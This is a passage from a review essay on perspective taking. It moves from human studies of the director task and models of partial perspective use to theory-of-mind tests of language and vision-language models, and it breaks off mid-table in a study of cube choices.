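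Keysar's figures therefore overstate how often listeners would make mistakes with an ordinary partner, and they do not show why listeners sometimes neglect the director's view. Listeners may find her view difficult to use in the moment, or they may decide, without much thought, that they don't need it. A direct test would keep the director's words the same and change only how careful listeners expect her to be. If listeners made fewer errors when they expected her to be careless, then trusting her to be careful would be at least part of the cause of the original errors.

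## Formal accounts of partial use

Listeners in the director task take the hidden object less often than they would if they ignored the director's view, but more often than they would if they relied on that view alone. Psychologists have proposed three explanations. People may start from their own view and correct it too little, give some weight to both views throughout, or put in only as much effort as they expect to be worthwhile.

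### Starting from one's own view

Keysar and colleagues thought that listeners in the candle game started from their own view and then corrected it. They called the starting point an "egocentric heuristic", a tendency to consider any object that, from the listener's own view, the speaker could mean, even if it is not in common ground. They softened the claim in a footnote, allowing that an object might attract less attention from the start because the speaker cannot see it.

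*Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) turned this idea into a more exact theory. On their account, a person begins by assuming that someone else sees things as he does. If he realises that this can't be right, he moves away from his own view in small steps and stops at the first estimate that seems plausible. Usually a range of estimates would be plausible, and because he approaches that range from his own side, he tends to stop too close to his own view.

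In an earlier study, students put on a T-shirt with an embarrassing picture, such as one of the rapper Vanilla Ice, and estimated how many people in a room could name the person pictured. They tended to guess too high. Of these students, 73% said they had considered another number first, and 72% of those had considered a higher one. This is consistent with students starting from how conspicuous the shirt felt and adjusting downward.

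Epley and colleagues then had 70 students listen to phone messages from a man called Tom. In one, he tells his friend Steve that you have to see a certain comedian "to believe how hilarious he really is". Students who had read that Tom loved the show would take this as sincere, and those who had read that he hated it would take it as sarcastic. Steve did not know whether Tom had loved or hated the show.

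Scores ranged from -1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic). Students who judged what Tom meant averaged 0.61 after bad events and -0.52 after good ones. Those who predicted how the recipient would take the message averaged 0.34 and -0.27. The recipient knew nothing about the events, so these last two scores should have been the same. The students allowed for his ignorance, but by a little less than half as much as they should have.

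This shows that people only partly correct their own view, but not that they do so in steps. Someone who gave Steve's view a weight of 0.46 and their own 0.54 would produce the same gap. Other experiments in the paper provide more evidence about the process. People took longer to say that someone else would perceive a thing differently than to say that the other person would perceive it as they did. They were more egocentric when hurried and less so when they had an incentive to be accurate. They were also more egocentric when inclined to accept plausible answers that they reached early. The last finding is the most distinctive, because it concerns the point at which people stop adjusting.

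The account suits estimates on a scale better than choices between objects. A student can adjust an estimate from 80% to 60% to 50%, but a listener choosing between two candles has no intermediate option. The listener could still consider the smallest candle, reject it and consider the next one, which would explain the delays in the candle game. The listeners who looked at the big duck before they heard the noun are harder to explain, because they seem to have used the speaker's view before they had made any mistake to correct.

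### Weighing two views at once

Heller, Parisien and Stevenson proposed in 2016 that listeners use both views at the same time. How much each view counts depends on a perspective weight, *w*, which runs from 0 (only one's own view) to 1 (only the partner's). In the form that Hawkins and colleagues use, the listener's rule is:

chance of choosing an object = *w* × (its chance from the director's view) + (1 − *w*) × (its chance from one's own view)

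Suppose the director asks for "the small candle" and the smallest candle is hidden from her. The hidden candle has no chance of being the right one from her view, but some chance, *q*, from the listener's own view. The director's part of the sum is therefore zero, and the listener takes the hidden candle with probability (1 − *w*)*q*.

If *w* is 0.55 and both candles fit the words equally well, *q* is 0.5 and the chance of an error is 0.45 × 0.5, or 0.225. If the hidden candle fits much better, so that *q* is 0.9, the chance rises to 0.405. These numbers illustrate the rule and are not fitted to data.

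The rule explains how a good fit can lead to more errors even though the director cannot mean an object she doesn't know about. It also shows that an error rate alone does not determine the listener's weight. A listener with a weight of only 0.19 would also take the hidden candle 40.5% of the time if *q* were 0.5.

In *Combining Multiple Perspectives in Language Production*, Mozuraitis, Stevenson and Heller (2016) describe the original, more detailed version of the rule. For each view, it multiplies the chance that the speaker would refer to an object at all by the chance that she would use those particular words for it, given the other objects around. For example, she would probably use the word "small" for a candle next to a bigger one, but not for a candle on its own.

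Mozuraitis and colleagues extended the idea to speakers. In their experiment, 80 people asked a partner to move objects, some of which were misleading, such as a crayon that looked like a Lego block. When a speaker wanted an ordinary crayon and knew that the "Lego block" was also a crayon, she had a reason to add a detail, as in "the longish crayon". But if her partner had not seen that the block was a crayon, "the crayon" would have been enough.

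Speakers added a detail in 65% of these cases. The researchers estimated from other trials that speakers would add one 100% of the time if they considered only their own view, and 26% of the time if they considered only their partner's. A weight of 0.47 on the partner's view gives the observed 65%.

They also used this weight to predict how often speakers would add a detail when asking for a real Lego block, and considered it a strength of the model that one number could account for both results. But the two views lead to almost the same prediction for the Lego block (84% and 89%), so nearly any weight would have predicted that result about as well, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the crayons.

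A weight of 0.47 could mean that every description reflects both views, as in the theory, or that speakers consider only their partner's view 47% of the time and only their own the rest of the time. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so speakers' choices alone cannot distinguish them.

### Different weights in different experiments

Later studies found very different weights. Heller and Stevenson (2018), in *Modelling reference production using the simultaneity approach*, analysed an experiment in which speakers described an object, such as a candle, while a second one was visible only to them. The best weight was 0.92. They suggested that the partner's view counted for more here because a dark background marked the hidden objects, whereas the speakers with the crayons had to remember who had seen what.

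Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller (2020), in *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication*, studied 152 people who took turns as speaker and listener. Speakers included a size word such as "big" 8% of the time when the object was the only one of its kind, 98% when both players could see a second one of a different size, and 66% when only the speaker could see the second one. These rates imply a weight of 0.36 on the listener's view. A grey background marked the private objects in this experiment too, so clear visual marking is not enough to produce a high weight.

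| | What the partners did not share | Weight on the partner's view |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers, Mozuraitis and colleagues | knowledge of what an object was for | 0.47 |
| Speakers, Heller and Stevenson | sight of some objects | 0.92 |
| Speakers, Ryskin and colleagues | sight of some objects | 0.36 |
| Listeners, Ryskin and colleagues | sight of some objects | 0.73 |

(Some of these papers report the weight on a person's own view, which is 1 minus the figure given here.)

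The researchers calculated the listeners' weight from eye movements. To do so, they had to assume that the share of looks at an object equals the probability the listener assigns to it being the right one. They consider this a simple starting point that is probably not ideal, so the listeners' weight may not be on the same scale as the speakers'.

People also have reasons to keep both their own view and their partner's in mind. Mozuraitis and colleagues point out that a speaker who wants to tell her partner something new has to know what she knows that he doesn't, and that when she asks a question, she has to know what he knows that she doesn't. She is also only guessing at his view. He might have noticed, for instance, that the Lego block was made of wax.

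### What the effort is worth

The weighting rule does not explain why a person has one weight and not another. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that considering a partner's view takes effort, and that people put in as much as it is worth. They call this account resource-rational, because it treats people as making good use of limited mental resources. The best weight is the one that gives the highest value of:

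expected accuracy − β × *w*

Expected accuracy is the probability that the listener chooses the right object, and β sets how heavily effort counts against accuracy. When β is 0, the best weight on the partner's view is 1, because increasing the weight only makes success more likely. The best weight falls to 0 when β is very large.

In a preprint of the paper, Hawkins and colleagues simulated speakers and listeners with β set to 0.1 and found a best weight of 0.33 for speakers and 0.55 for listeners. The version published in 2021 used somewhat different settings, with β at 0.2, and found best weights of 0.36 and 0.51. The researchers chose these values of β and did not measure them in people, so the simulations show that partial use can be a sensible policy, but not that people settle on it for this reason.

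The best weight can fall between 0 and 1 only if the gains in accuracy shrink as *w* rises. In this formula, equal increases in *w* carry equal penalties. If they also added equal amounts to accuracy, it would be worth making either all of them or none, so the best weight would be 1 or 0. Suppose instead that raising *w* from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.3 to accuracy, that raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only another 0.1, and that each increase carries a penalty of 0.2. A person should then stop at 0.5.

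The candle example does not meet this condition. The listener chooses correctly with probability 1 − (1 − *w*)*q*, which rises at a constant rate as *w* increases, so he should rely entirely on the director's view if β is less than *q* and entirely on his own if β is greater. The simulated listener is more complicated. His best weight lies between these extremes, so his accuracy must level off at some point. Hawkins and colleagues do not explain which part of the model causes this.

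Accuracy depends on the simulated speaker's words, which change only at certain weights. In the 2021 simulation, she switches from "the square" to "the blue square" at a weight of 0.36, and to "the blue checked square" at 0.72. Raising the weight between these points takes more effort without changing what she says. Her best weight, 0.36, is the lowest one at which she mentions the colour.

Treating each increase in effort as equally burdensome is a simplification. If each increase were more burdensome than the one before, partial use could be best even if the gains from added effort did not shrink.

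### Speakers with a weight near 1

Speakers in the first of Hawkins and colleagues' two experiments did not show partial use. They described shapes while curtains hid some of the squares from them, and a weight near 1 fit their behaviour best. A model in which speakers always took full account of what might be behind the curtains did better than one in which they could mix the two views, after the comparison penalised the mixed model's extra flexibility.

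This fits poorly with a theory meant to explain intermediate weights. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the game was too easy to give players a reason to save effort. This would also explain why listeners did so well in their pilot experiment with the same shapes.

But the evidence that the game was easy is mostly that people did well at it. Until someone measures the difficulty separately, the account can explain any weight, high or low, by assuming that the game was easy or hard. The speakers may also have done well because they could see nothing that their partners couldn't. They only had to remember that there might be something behind the curtains, while the speakers with the crayons had to disregard something they knew.

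### Load, practice and unhelpful partners

People rely more on their own view when they are busy or in a hurry. Anchoring and adjustment predicts this because people with less time or attention stop correcting sooner. The resource-rational account predicts it because a distracting task makes effort more burdensome. The weighting rule makes no prediction about load without an added assumption about what sets the weight, although Mozuraitis and colleagues think that completely suppressing one's own view may be taxing. Incentives for accuracy do not help to decide between the first two accounts, because a person with more to gain should correct for longer under the first and find it worthwhile to give the other person's view more weight under the second.

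Their predictions about practice are less definite. On the anchoring account, practice should help if it speeds up corrections or makes people less easily satisfied with an answer. On the resource-rational account, practice should raise the weight if it reduces the effort, but it could lower the weight if it teaches a listener that his partner is very careful.

Ryskin and colleagues found that the weight on the partner's perspective rose from 0.27 in the first half of the session to 0.43 in the second for speakers, and from 0.57 to 0.80 for listeners. Participants kept swapping roles, so they may have learned what the other role was like. The rise for speakers is more convincing, because a direct test found no systematic change in where listeners looked during the session.

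The accounts differ most over unhelpful partners. In the resource-rational model, a listener who keeps hearing very short descriptions infers that the speaker is giving little thought to what he can see. He can rely on her less to prevent misunderstandings, so his own effort to take her perspective becomes more useful. In a simulation, the optimal weight on her perspective rose steadily as he heard more one-word descriptions. Anchoring and adjustment includes no such inference, though repeated mistakes might make a listener more demanding about which answers he accepts.

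The model also predicts that listeners' errors in the second experiment by Hawkins and colleagues would fall faster with scripted directors, whose wording was less helpful than listeners expected. The researchers found no sign of this (*p* = 0.79), so the fall in errors may just reflect practice at the game.

Another result suggests that people adjust less finely than the model implies. Ryskin and colleagues predicted where listeners looked more accurately from the average speaker's habits than from the habits of the listener's own partner. However, estimates for individual partners are noisy, which may have hidden some adaptation.

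Heller and Stevenson compared two kinds of trial. In one, a speaker who relied on her own view would say "the small candle" to a partner who saw only one candle, which would do no harm. In the other, she would say "the medium candle" to a partner who saw two, which might confuse him. If people put in more effort when it matters more, her weight should be higher in the second case. But the weight they estimated for each speaker from one kind of trial closely predicted her behaviour on the other (correlations of 0.99 and 0.93). The average weight was already above 0.9, however, so it had little room to rise.

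Hawkins and colleagues think people may learn good habits over many years and many partners, then make small adjustments. They do not think people work out the best weight afresh in every conversation, because this would take more effort than it saved. The habit account is plausible and would explain why people respond so little to a particular partner or risk. But the more fixed the habit is, the harder it is to distinguish from the egocentric tendency that the account was supposed to replace.

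### Having an ability that one uses by degrees

If use is a matter of degree, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a listener used his theory of mind on a particular trial. Two listeners might both give the director's view a weight of 0.55, and one might take the right candle while the other takes the hidden one. A tester would record a pass for the first and a failure for the second, although both used the ability to the same extent.

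A person's ability is better described by how much weight he can give his partner's view in favourable conditions. Someone who relies on his own view when rushed, but on his partner's after a reminder or an example, has the ability. If the weight stays near 0 whatever the tester tries, there is no evidence that he has it, although something the tester didn't try might still raise the weight.

The experiment with the torches shows how much a weight might change. Listeners made egocentric errors about 56% of the time without the worked example and 5% with it. If their own view had always favoured the hidden object (a *q* of 1), their average weight under the weighting rule would be 0.44 without the example and 0.95 with it. These weights are only an illustration, but such a large change would be hard to explain if the listeners had lacked the ability.

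A weight describes what people choose, not how they think. A listener who skips every blocked slot without thinking about the director still has a weight of 1, because he makes the same choices as someone who relies fully on her view.

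## Written tests of whether language models apply the beliefs they recognise

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Because these models work in writing, researchers usually test them for theory of mind with short stories. Many models can say what a character knows but then predict or judge her behaviour as if she knew something else. The listener who reaches for the smallest candle despite knowing that the director cannot see it makes a similar mistake, but researchers disagree about whether the two mistakes have the same explanation.

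### Passing the false-belief test

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes how the dispute developed. The psychologist Michal Kosinski compared 11 models with children on two kinds of false-belief story. In one, someone moves an object while a character is away, as in the story of Maxi's chocolate. In the other, a character finds a container with a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate". OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. Kosinski argued that either theory of mind had emerged in the models without anyone intending it, or the tests do not measure theory of mind in people either.

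Other researchers soon reported that GPT-4 matched or beat adults at recognising indirect requests and misdirection. But the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to the stories could make models answer wrongly. When the bag of popcorn was transparent, models that had passed the original test still predicted that the character would believe the label. *FANToM* (2023) concluded from larger comparisons that models had not reached human level.

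These failures are not conclusive. A model might fail the story about the transparent bag because it does not connect transparency with seeing, which is a problem with physical reasoning. In a later experiment, people also did worse on the altered stories, though not nearly as badly as the models.

Passing a test is not conclusive either. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Companies may also train their models on published test questions, so a newer model could pass a test that an older one failed without being any better at reasoning about beliefs.

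In 2023, Zhou and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could keep track of what characters believed but had trouble working out what to do in light of those beliefs. To study this gap, researchers need to ask several questions about the same story.

### Mary and the mouldy chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote a test of this kind. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions:

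1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

The first question is explicit because it is directly about what Mary knows. The other two are applied questions. Mary will pay, and paying is reasonable, because she doesn't know about the mould. The story never mentions what she sees or thinks, so the model has to work out that nobody can see into a closed can.

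The test has 1,147 stories in ten everyday settings, including locked phones and second-hand goods with hidden flaws. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and Gu and colleagues kept those that three human annotators all judged sound. The published version reports results for 21 models, the newest being GPT-5, from August 2025. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

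| Correct answers | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They did better on the applied questions than most of the other models, but GPT-5 did worse than o1-preview, a model about a year older. In a sample of 50 stories, people were much more consistent across the three questions than the models.

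A score of 10% or 15% is too low to come from guessing. These models usually chose the answer that would be right if Mary knew about the mould. This is a close written equivalent of the egocentric error, because the answer fits what the reader knows instead of what Mary knows.

However, the test has a weakness, because the main character is unaware in every story. The right answer to the first question is therefore always "no", and the right answer to the third is always that the action was reasonable. A model that generally tends to answer negatively would do very well on the first and very badly on the third without inferring what anyone knows. Stories in which Mary does know about the mould would reveal this tendency, but Gu and colleagues left them out because a model could answer them correctly from the facts alone. They did reword the third question in several ways, and the three models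 they tried never scored above 30%.

The second question is better evidence because its options are two different actions rather than "yes" and "no". But the wording of the story could still mislead a model. Hu and colleagues point out that when a scene is described in words, readers assume every detail is there for a reason. A story that opens with mouldy chips suggests that the mould will matter, which might make "report the mould" seem the more likely continuation. This would explain the models' errors, but they would still count as errors, because people read the same sentences and are rarely misled.

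### Hints that help and hints that do not

Gu and colleagues also tested whether hints would improve the answers. The simplest hint asked the model to think step by step. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o never considered whether the neighbour knew about the snake. It reasoned that he would worry about safety because there was a snake in the toolbox, and concluded that he would keep his distance and call animal control.

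| Hint added to the prompt | GPT-4o, behaviour | GPT-4o, judgement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 15.3% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| Consider everyone's mental state | 47.3% | 14.9% | 68.9% | 27.1% |
| Think step by step | 62.8% | 39.2% | 77.2% | 39.4% |
| The model's own answer to the awareness question | 82.8% | 42.2% | 96.9% | 84.1% |
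| Think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4% | 86.7% | 92.7% | 77.8% |
| The last two together | 93.5% | 94.7% | 96.9% | 96.5% |

As in the experiment with the torches, specific guidance helped far more than a general reminder to consider everyone's mental state, which had almost no effect.

If an adult improved from 49.5% to 93.5% after a hint, most psychologists would say that he had the ability all along. Gu and colleagues instead think that the models cannot yet apply theory of mind reliably by themselves, and that needing such specific hints is a sign of fragility. Both interpretations fit the results. But with a hint to think about what each person is aware of, a model no longer has to choose what to think about, which is much of what spontaneous use requires.

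### Missing capacity or unused competence

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, set out to test these two interpretations. They define the gap as

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly, but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions and 26.2% of the judgement questions. Its accuracy on the two applied types together was 27.5%, a gap of 71.9 percentage points from its awareness score. Its average over all three types was 51.5%, which looks like guessing and hides this gap. A gap near zero does not necessarily mean that a model does well, since it can be equally bad at awareness and applied questions.

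Saxena and colleagues consider two hypotheses. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to a prediction, or it may have the relevant social knowledge but not consistently apply it under ordinary testing. If the second hypothesis is right, suitable help should bring out the ability, a process researchers call elicitation.

The researchers tried three kinds of help. The first, a reminder taken from Gu and colleagues, added the model's own answer to the awareness question to the prompt. The second, a worked example, added an answered behaviour question from the same family of stories. The third, brief training at test time, used an answered question of this kind to adjust a small set of numbers added to the model. The researchers made this adjustment in three steps and undid it before the next question.

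| Llama-3.1-8B | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Brief training | 99.2% | 37.1% | 26.4% |
| Reminder | 99.2% | 63.2% | 34.0% |
| Reminder and brief training | 99.8% | 69.7% | 33.7% |
| Worked example | 99.4% | 66.0% | 14.0% |

The reminder accounts for most of the improvement in behaviour prediction. It is the best evidence for unused competence, because the only fact it adds is one the model had already given. But it also signals that Mary's awareness is relevant.

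The worked example is harder to interpret. It more than doubled accuracy on behaviour but nearly halved it on judgement. Someone who had learned from the example to consider what Mary knows should have found both questions easier. The model may instead have learned something narrower about how to answer behaviour questions. Qwen-2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed the same pattern, rising from 50.7% to 60.5% on behaviour and falling from 74.0% to 45.4% on judgement. OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B improved on both, though its judgement score only rose from 3.1% to 26.8%. (Without help, this model got every awareness question right and almost every judgement question wrong, as a model with a strong tendency towards negative answers would.)

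Saxena and colleagues caution that although such improvements show that ordinary testing understates what a model can achieve, they do not show that the model already had the necessary knowledge, because an answered example may supply some of what was missing. In one of their comparisons, they used Hi-ToM, a test of nested beliefs such as what Alice thinks Bob thinks. Brief training on answered questions raised Llama's accuracy from 41.4% to 54.4%, while training on the stories without the answers did not raise it.

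Conversely, persistent errors may only mean that nobody has tried the right kind of help. On DynToM, a test of how characters' mental states change over five scenes, the researchers gave the models a table of the correct mental states. Qwen still answered only 42.2% of the questions correctly, Llama 22.0% and GPT-oss 14.5%, where guessing would give about 14%. These results look more like a missing capacity, but Saxena and colleagues leave the question open. Overall, they lean towards the view that the ability to apply theory of mind is often latent rather than absent.

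The size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure it. Gu and colleagues had the models write an answer, while Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the first study's scores imply a gap of about 52 points, and the second reports 21. The prompts may also have differed, but such a large difference between two studies of the same model and stories means the gap is not a precise measure of anything in the model.

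All three models in the 2026 study are small, with roughly 7 to 20 billion adjustable numbers, and Saxena and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to the most capable models available. The GPT-5 result shows that the gap was not confined to small models in 2025. Neither study covers the much stronger models that have come out since then.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

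Mary never reacts to anything the model says. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that tests should instead measure whether a model can adapt to a partner. They call the ability to predict what others will do "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to respond sensibly to what others do "functional" theory of mind. They say testers can assume that a person who predicts a partner's behaviour will use the prediction when deciding what to do, but can't safely assume this of a language model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between making a prediction and acting on it a knowing-doing gap.

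Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, a player who always plays paper gets 1 point per round, while one who chooses at random averages 0. Llama-2 70B predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but averaged 0.97 points per round less than perfect play, barely better than choosing at random. If it had acted on its own predictions, it would have averaged only about 0.05 points per round less than perfect play.

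This is a clear case of a prediction that does not guide action. But predicting that a partner who has played rock 50 times will play it again requires no thought about a mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they define theory of mind by what it enables an agent to do. The failure to act on the prediction may also have little to do with minds. When the researchers told Llama-3 70B the partner's next move, leaving nothing to work out about the partner, it still fell 0.24 points per round short of perfect play. Riemer and colleagues attribute the difficulty to reasoning over a long record of earlier rounds.

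A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 produced the opposite result. It played almost perfectly against the same kind of partner, losing 0.07 points per round, but predicted the partner's moves correctly only 63.7% of the time, so its good play cannot have come from the predictions it gave when asked. People's answers to direct questions can also fail to show what guides their behaviour, as with the three-year-olds who looked at one place and named another.

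Riemer and colleagues call strong literal performance illusory when good responses do not follow from it, rather than treating the gap as a sign of an unused ability. This is a reasonable standard for someone choosing a model to work with people, but it doesn't settle whether a reminder could have turned the predictions into better play. When the researchers had Mixtral, another model, predict the partner's move before choosing its own, a large gap remained.

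### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement arises because "having" theory of mind can mean either giving the same answers as people or reaching those answers by the same kind of computation. A system can give the same answers without using the same kind of computation, as with the table of memorised sums. In their view, most evidence for theory of mind in models is about answers and most evidence against it is about computations, so both sets of evidence can be correct.

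They favour tests of the computation, but this does not commit them to either interpretation of the gap. A model might fail an applied question because it lacks the computation, or because the question also requires something else, such as knowing how shops work. They recommend that testers list these other requirements and include control questions that measure them separately.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tried to test the computation more directly. They reasoned that a theory of mind should be a single model of how mental states cause behaviour, so it should give matching answers to problems that differ only on the surface. In their first problem, a character can take fruit from a box beside him or from a basket 50 steps away. GPT-4o had to predict his choice from what he likes and what he thinks each container holds. The researchers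 tested all 243 combinations of his beliefs, his desires and the actual contents. GPT-4o's answers came closest to those of a rule-based model of human reasoning that accounts for beliefs, desires and effort.

The second problem replaced the containers with two film screenings, one in 5 minutes and one in 90, and the fruit with action films and romances. Every combination had an exact counterpart in the first problem, but GPT-4o's predictions in the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.78 when it had to infer what the character believed from what he did, and 0.18 when it had to infer what he liked. Within a single problem, GPT-4o also often failed to predict an action from the mental state it had inferred to explain that action.

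Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind. They give the clearest statement of the view that a model with inconsistent answers never had the ability. The inconsistency they found is stronger evidence than a single wrong answer, because their test required only that GPT-4o's answers be consistent with each other, not that it reason as people do.

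But the conclusion goes further than the evidence. They expected a real theory of mind to produce nearly perfect consistency, but report no comparable figures for people. Adults in the director task can say what the director sees and then act as if they had forgotten it, and nobody infers that they have no theory of mind. The two problems may not be equivalent either. Waiting an extra 85 minutes for a better film is a much bigger inconvenience than walking 50 steps for better fruit, so a consistent reasoner might sometimes choose differently in the two cases. The study also tested only one model, in November 2024.

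### Choosing the same word as an unseen partner

The most recent frontier model in these studies is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Sally-Anne*. Their game uses Schelling points, choices people settle on without communicating because each expects the other to find them obvious. In one example, two copies of a model play a tailor and a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win only if they pick the same one.

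The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which is related to both.
- If the tailor knows that his partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about him, they should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of fabric, and the tailor has to allow for that.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either job.

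Both players learn from the instructions exactly who knows what, so they don't have to infer it. They still have to use this information, and nobody asks them a question about it first.

Most of the 14 models did poorly when only one player knew the other's profession, usually because that player didn't account for what its partner didn't know. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time in the first two situations, but it struggled in the third unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. The other models mostly did even worse, typically because at least one player chose the word that suited its own profession. So even a model that uses this kind of information without prompting in one situation may need prompting in another.

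Rocca and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning. Many failures began with a mistake about who knew what, such as assuming that the partner knew something only the player knew, so these models were not just failing to apply a correct belief. In many other cases, the reasoning described both players' knowledge correctly, but the players still chose different words. These cases are closer to that of the listener who reaches for the hidden candle, though what a model writes before answering may not reflect how it arrived at the answer. The study therefore doesn't support a single explanation for all the failures. Rocca and colleagues suspect that models had earlier passed story tests partly by matching familiar plots.

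This was a small pilot with ten sets of words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the reasoning. The researchers did not test people, which matters most for the third situation. "Bicycle" is the odd one out on the list, but two strangers might not both choose it. Without human results, it is hard to know how much of the models' trouble comes from theory of mind and how much from the answer being less obvious than the game assumes.

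## The director task given to models that see images

A picture can show the important object without singling it out, unlike a story about mouldy chips. Vision-language models take pictures as well as text, so researchers can give them something close to the director task. Three studies did so in 2026, with conflicting results.

### Nine models and a hidden block

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, tested nine leading models on computer-drawn scenes of a table with three coloured blocks of different sizes. A director stood on the far side, and a partition hid one block from her. If the partition hid the largest block and she said "move the largest block to the right", the correct choice was the medium one.

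There were 12 scenes, and the models received three separate prompts about each:

1. Which blocks can the director see?
2. The director gives her instruction. Which block should the model move?
3. Both questions together, starting with what the director can see.

The researchers ran every prompt three times and counted the majority answer.

| Correct answers out of 12 | See (asked alone) | Move (asked alone) | See (asked together) | Move (asked together) |
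|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| All models | 71.3% | 12.0% | 63.9% | 59.3% |

When the models received only the instruction, they moved the hidden block in 77.8% of cases. Seven of them never moved the right block, while Gemini 3.0 Pro always did.

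Zhang and colleagues checked that the models could recognise the blocks and understood words like "largest". They removed the partition from one set of scenes and put the director on the model's side of the table in another, so the right block was the one that best fitted the words from the model's own view. All seven models tested this way chose it in at least 11 of 12 scenes. Kimi and Qwen were too slow to include. These results rule out simple confusion about the blocks, but a model that ignored the director completely would also pass.

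In another control, the researchers added a fourth block. Five of the six failing models still scored 0 when they received only the instruction, and Grok 4.3 scored 3. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a model either acts on the director's view or doesn't, and that the errors don't come from having too much to track. One extra block is a weak test of this, and it did make a difference when the models answered both questions, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 10 correct moves to 5.

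When the models answered both questions together, correct moves rose from 12.0% to 59.3% overall, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly listed what the director could see in 8 scenes but moved the right block in only 2, so in at least 6 scenes it identified what she could see and did not act on it. GPT-5.4, like Opus, did not improve, but it is a less clear example of this failure because most of its wrong moves came with a wrong list of the blocks she could see. Its list was correct in only 3 scenes, down from 10 when that was the only question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the right block in at least 3 scenes where its list was wrong.

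Zhang and colleagues also compared the models with people by subtracting the share of correct moves from the share of correct answers about what the director sees. The models' average gap was 0.59. They estimated from earlier studies that the gap is about 0.44 for adults and between 0.59 and 0.72 for children and adolescents. This comparison can mislead. Kimi's gap of 0.42 is close to the adult estimate only because Kimi did badly on both measures.

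Gemini did not repeat its perfect score on a different test of theory of mind. The same nine models described silent animations of two triangles, in which people tend to see one triangle coaxing or mocking the other. All nine described less intention than typical adults do. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 2.9 on a five-point scale, while adults average 4.3. However, the models saw 16 still frames instead of a film, and other AI models graded their descriptions.

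### When asking about the director's view causes errors

In October, a team that included three of the same researchers found that asking had the opposite effect. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) suspected that asking a model about the director's view might change the move it makes next. If so, a model that answers correctly about her view and then makes the wrong move has not necessarily failed to use what it knew.

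The researchers drew 160 scenes with three or four numbered cubes. In each scene, a partition hid the largest cube from the director. Each prompt included the director's instruction, "move the largest block", followed by the question "Which number will you move?" Some prompts added an earlier question about which blocks the director could see, but were otherwise identical. The researchers gave each prompt five times per scene, so every figure below comes from about 800 replies.

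| Replies that chose the hidden block | Request only | With the question about her view | With the question and an added explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | 1.5% |
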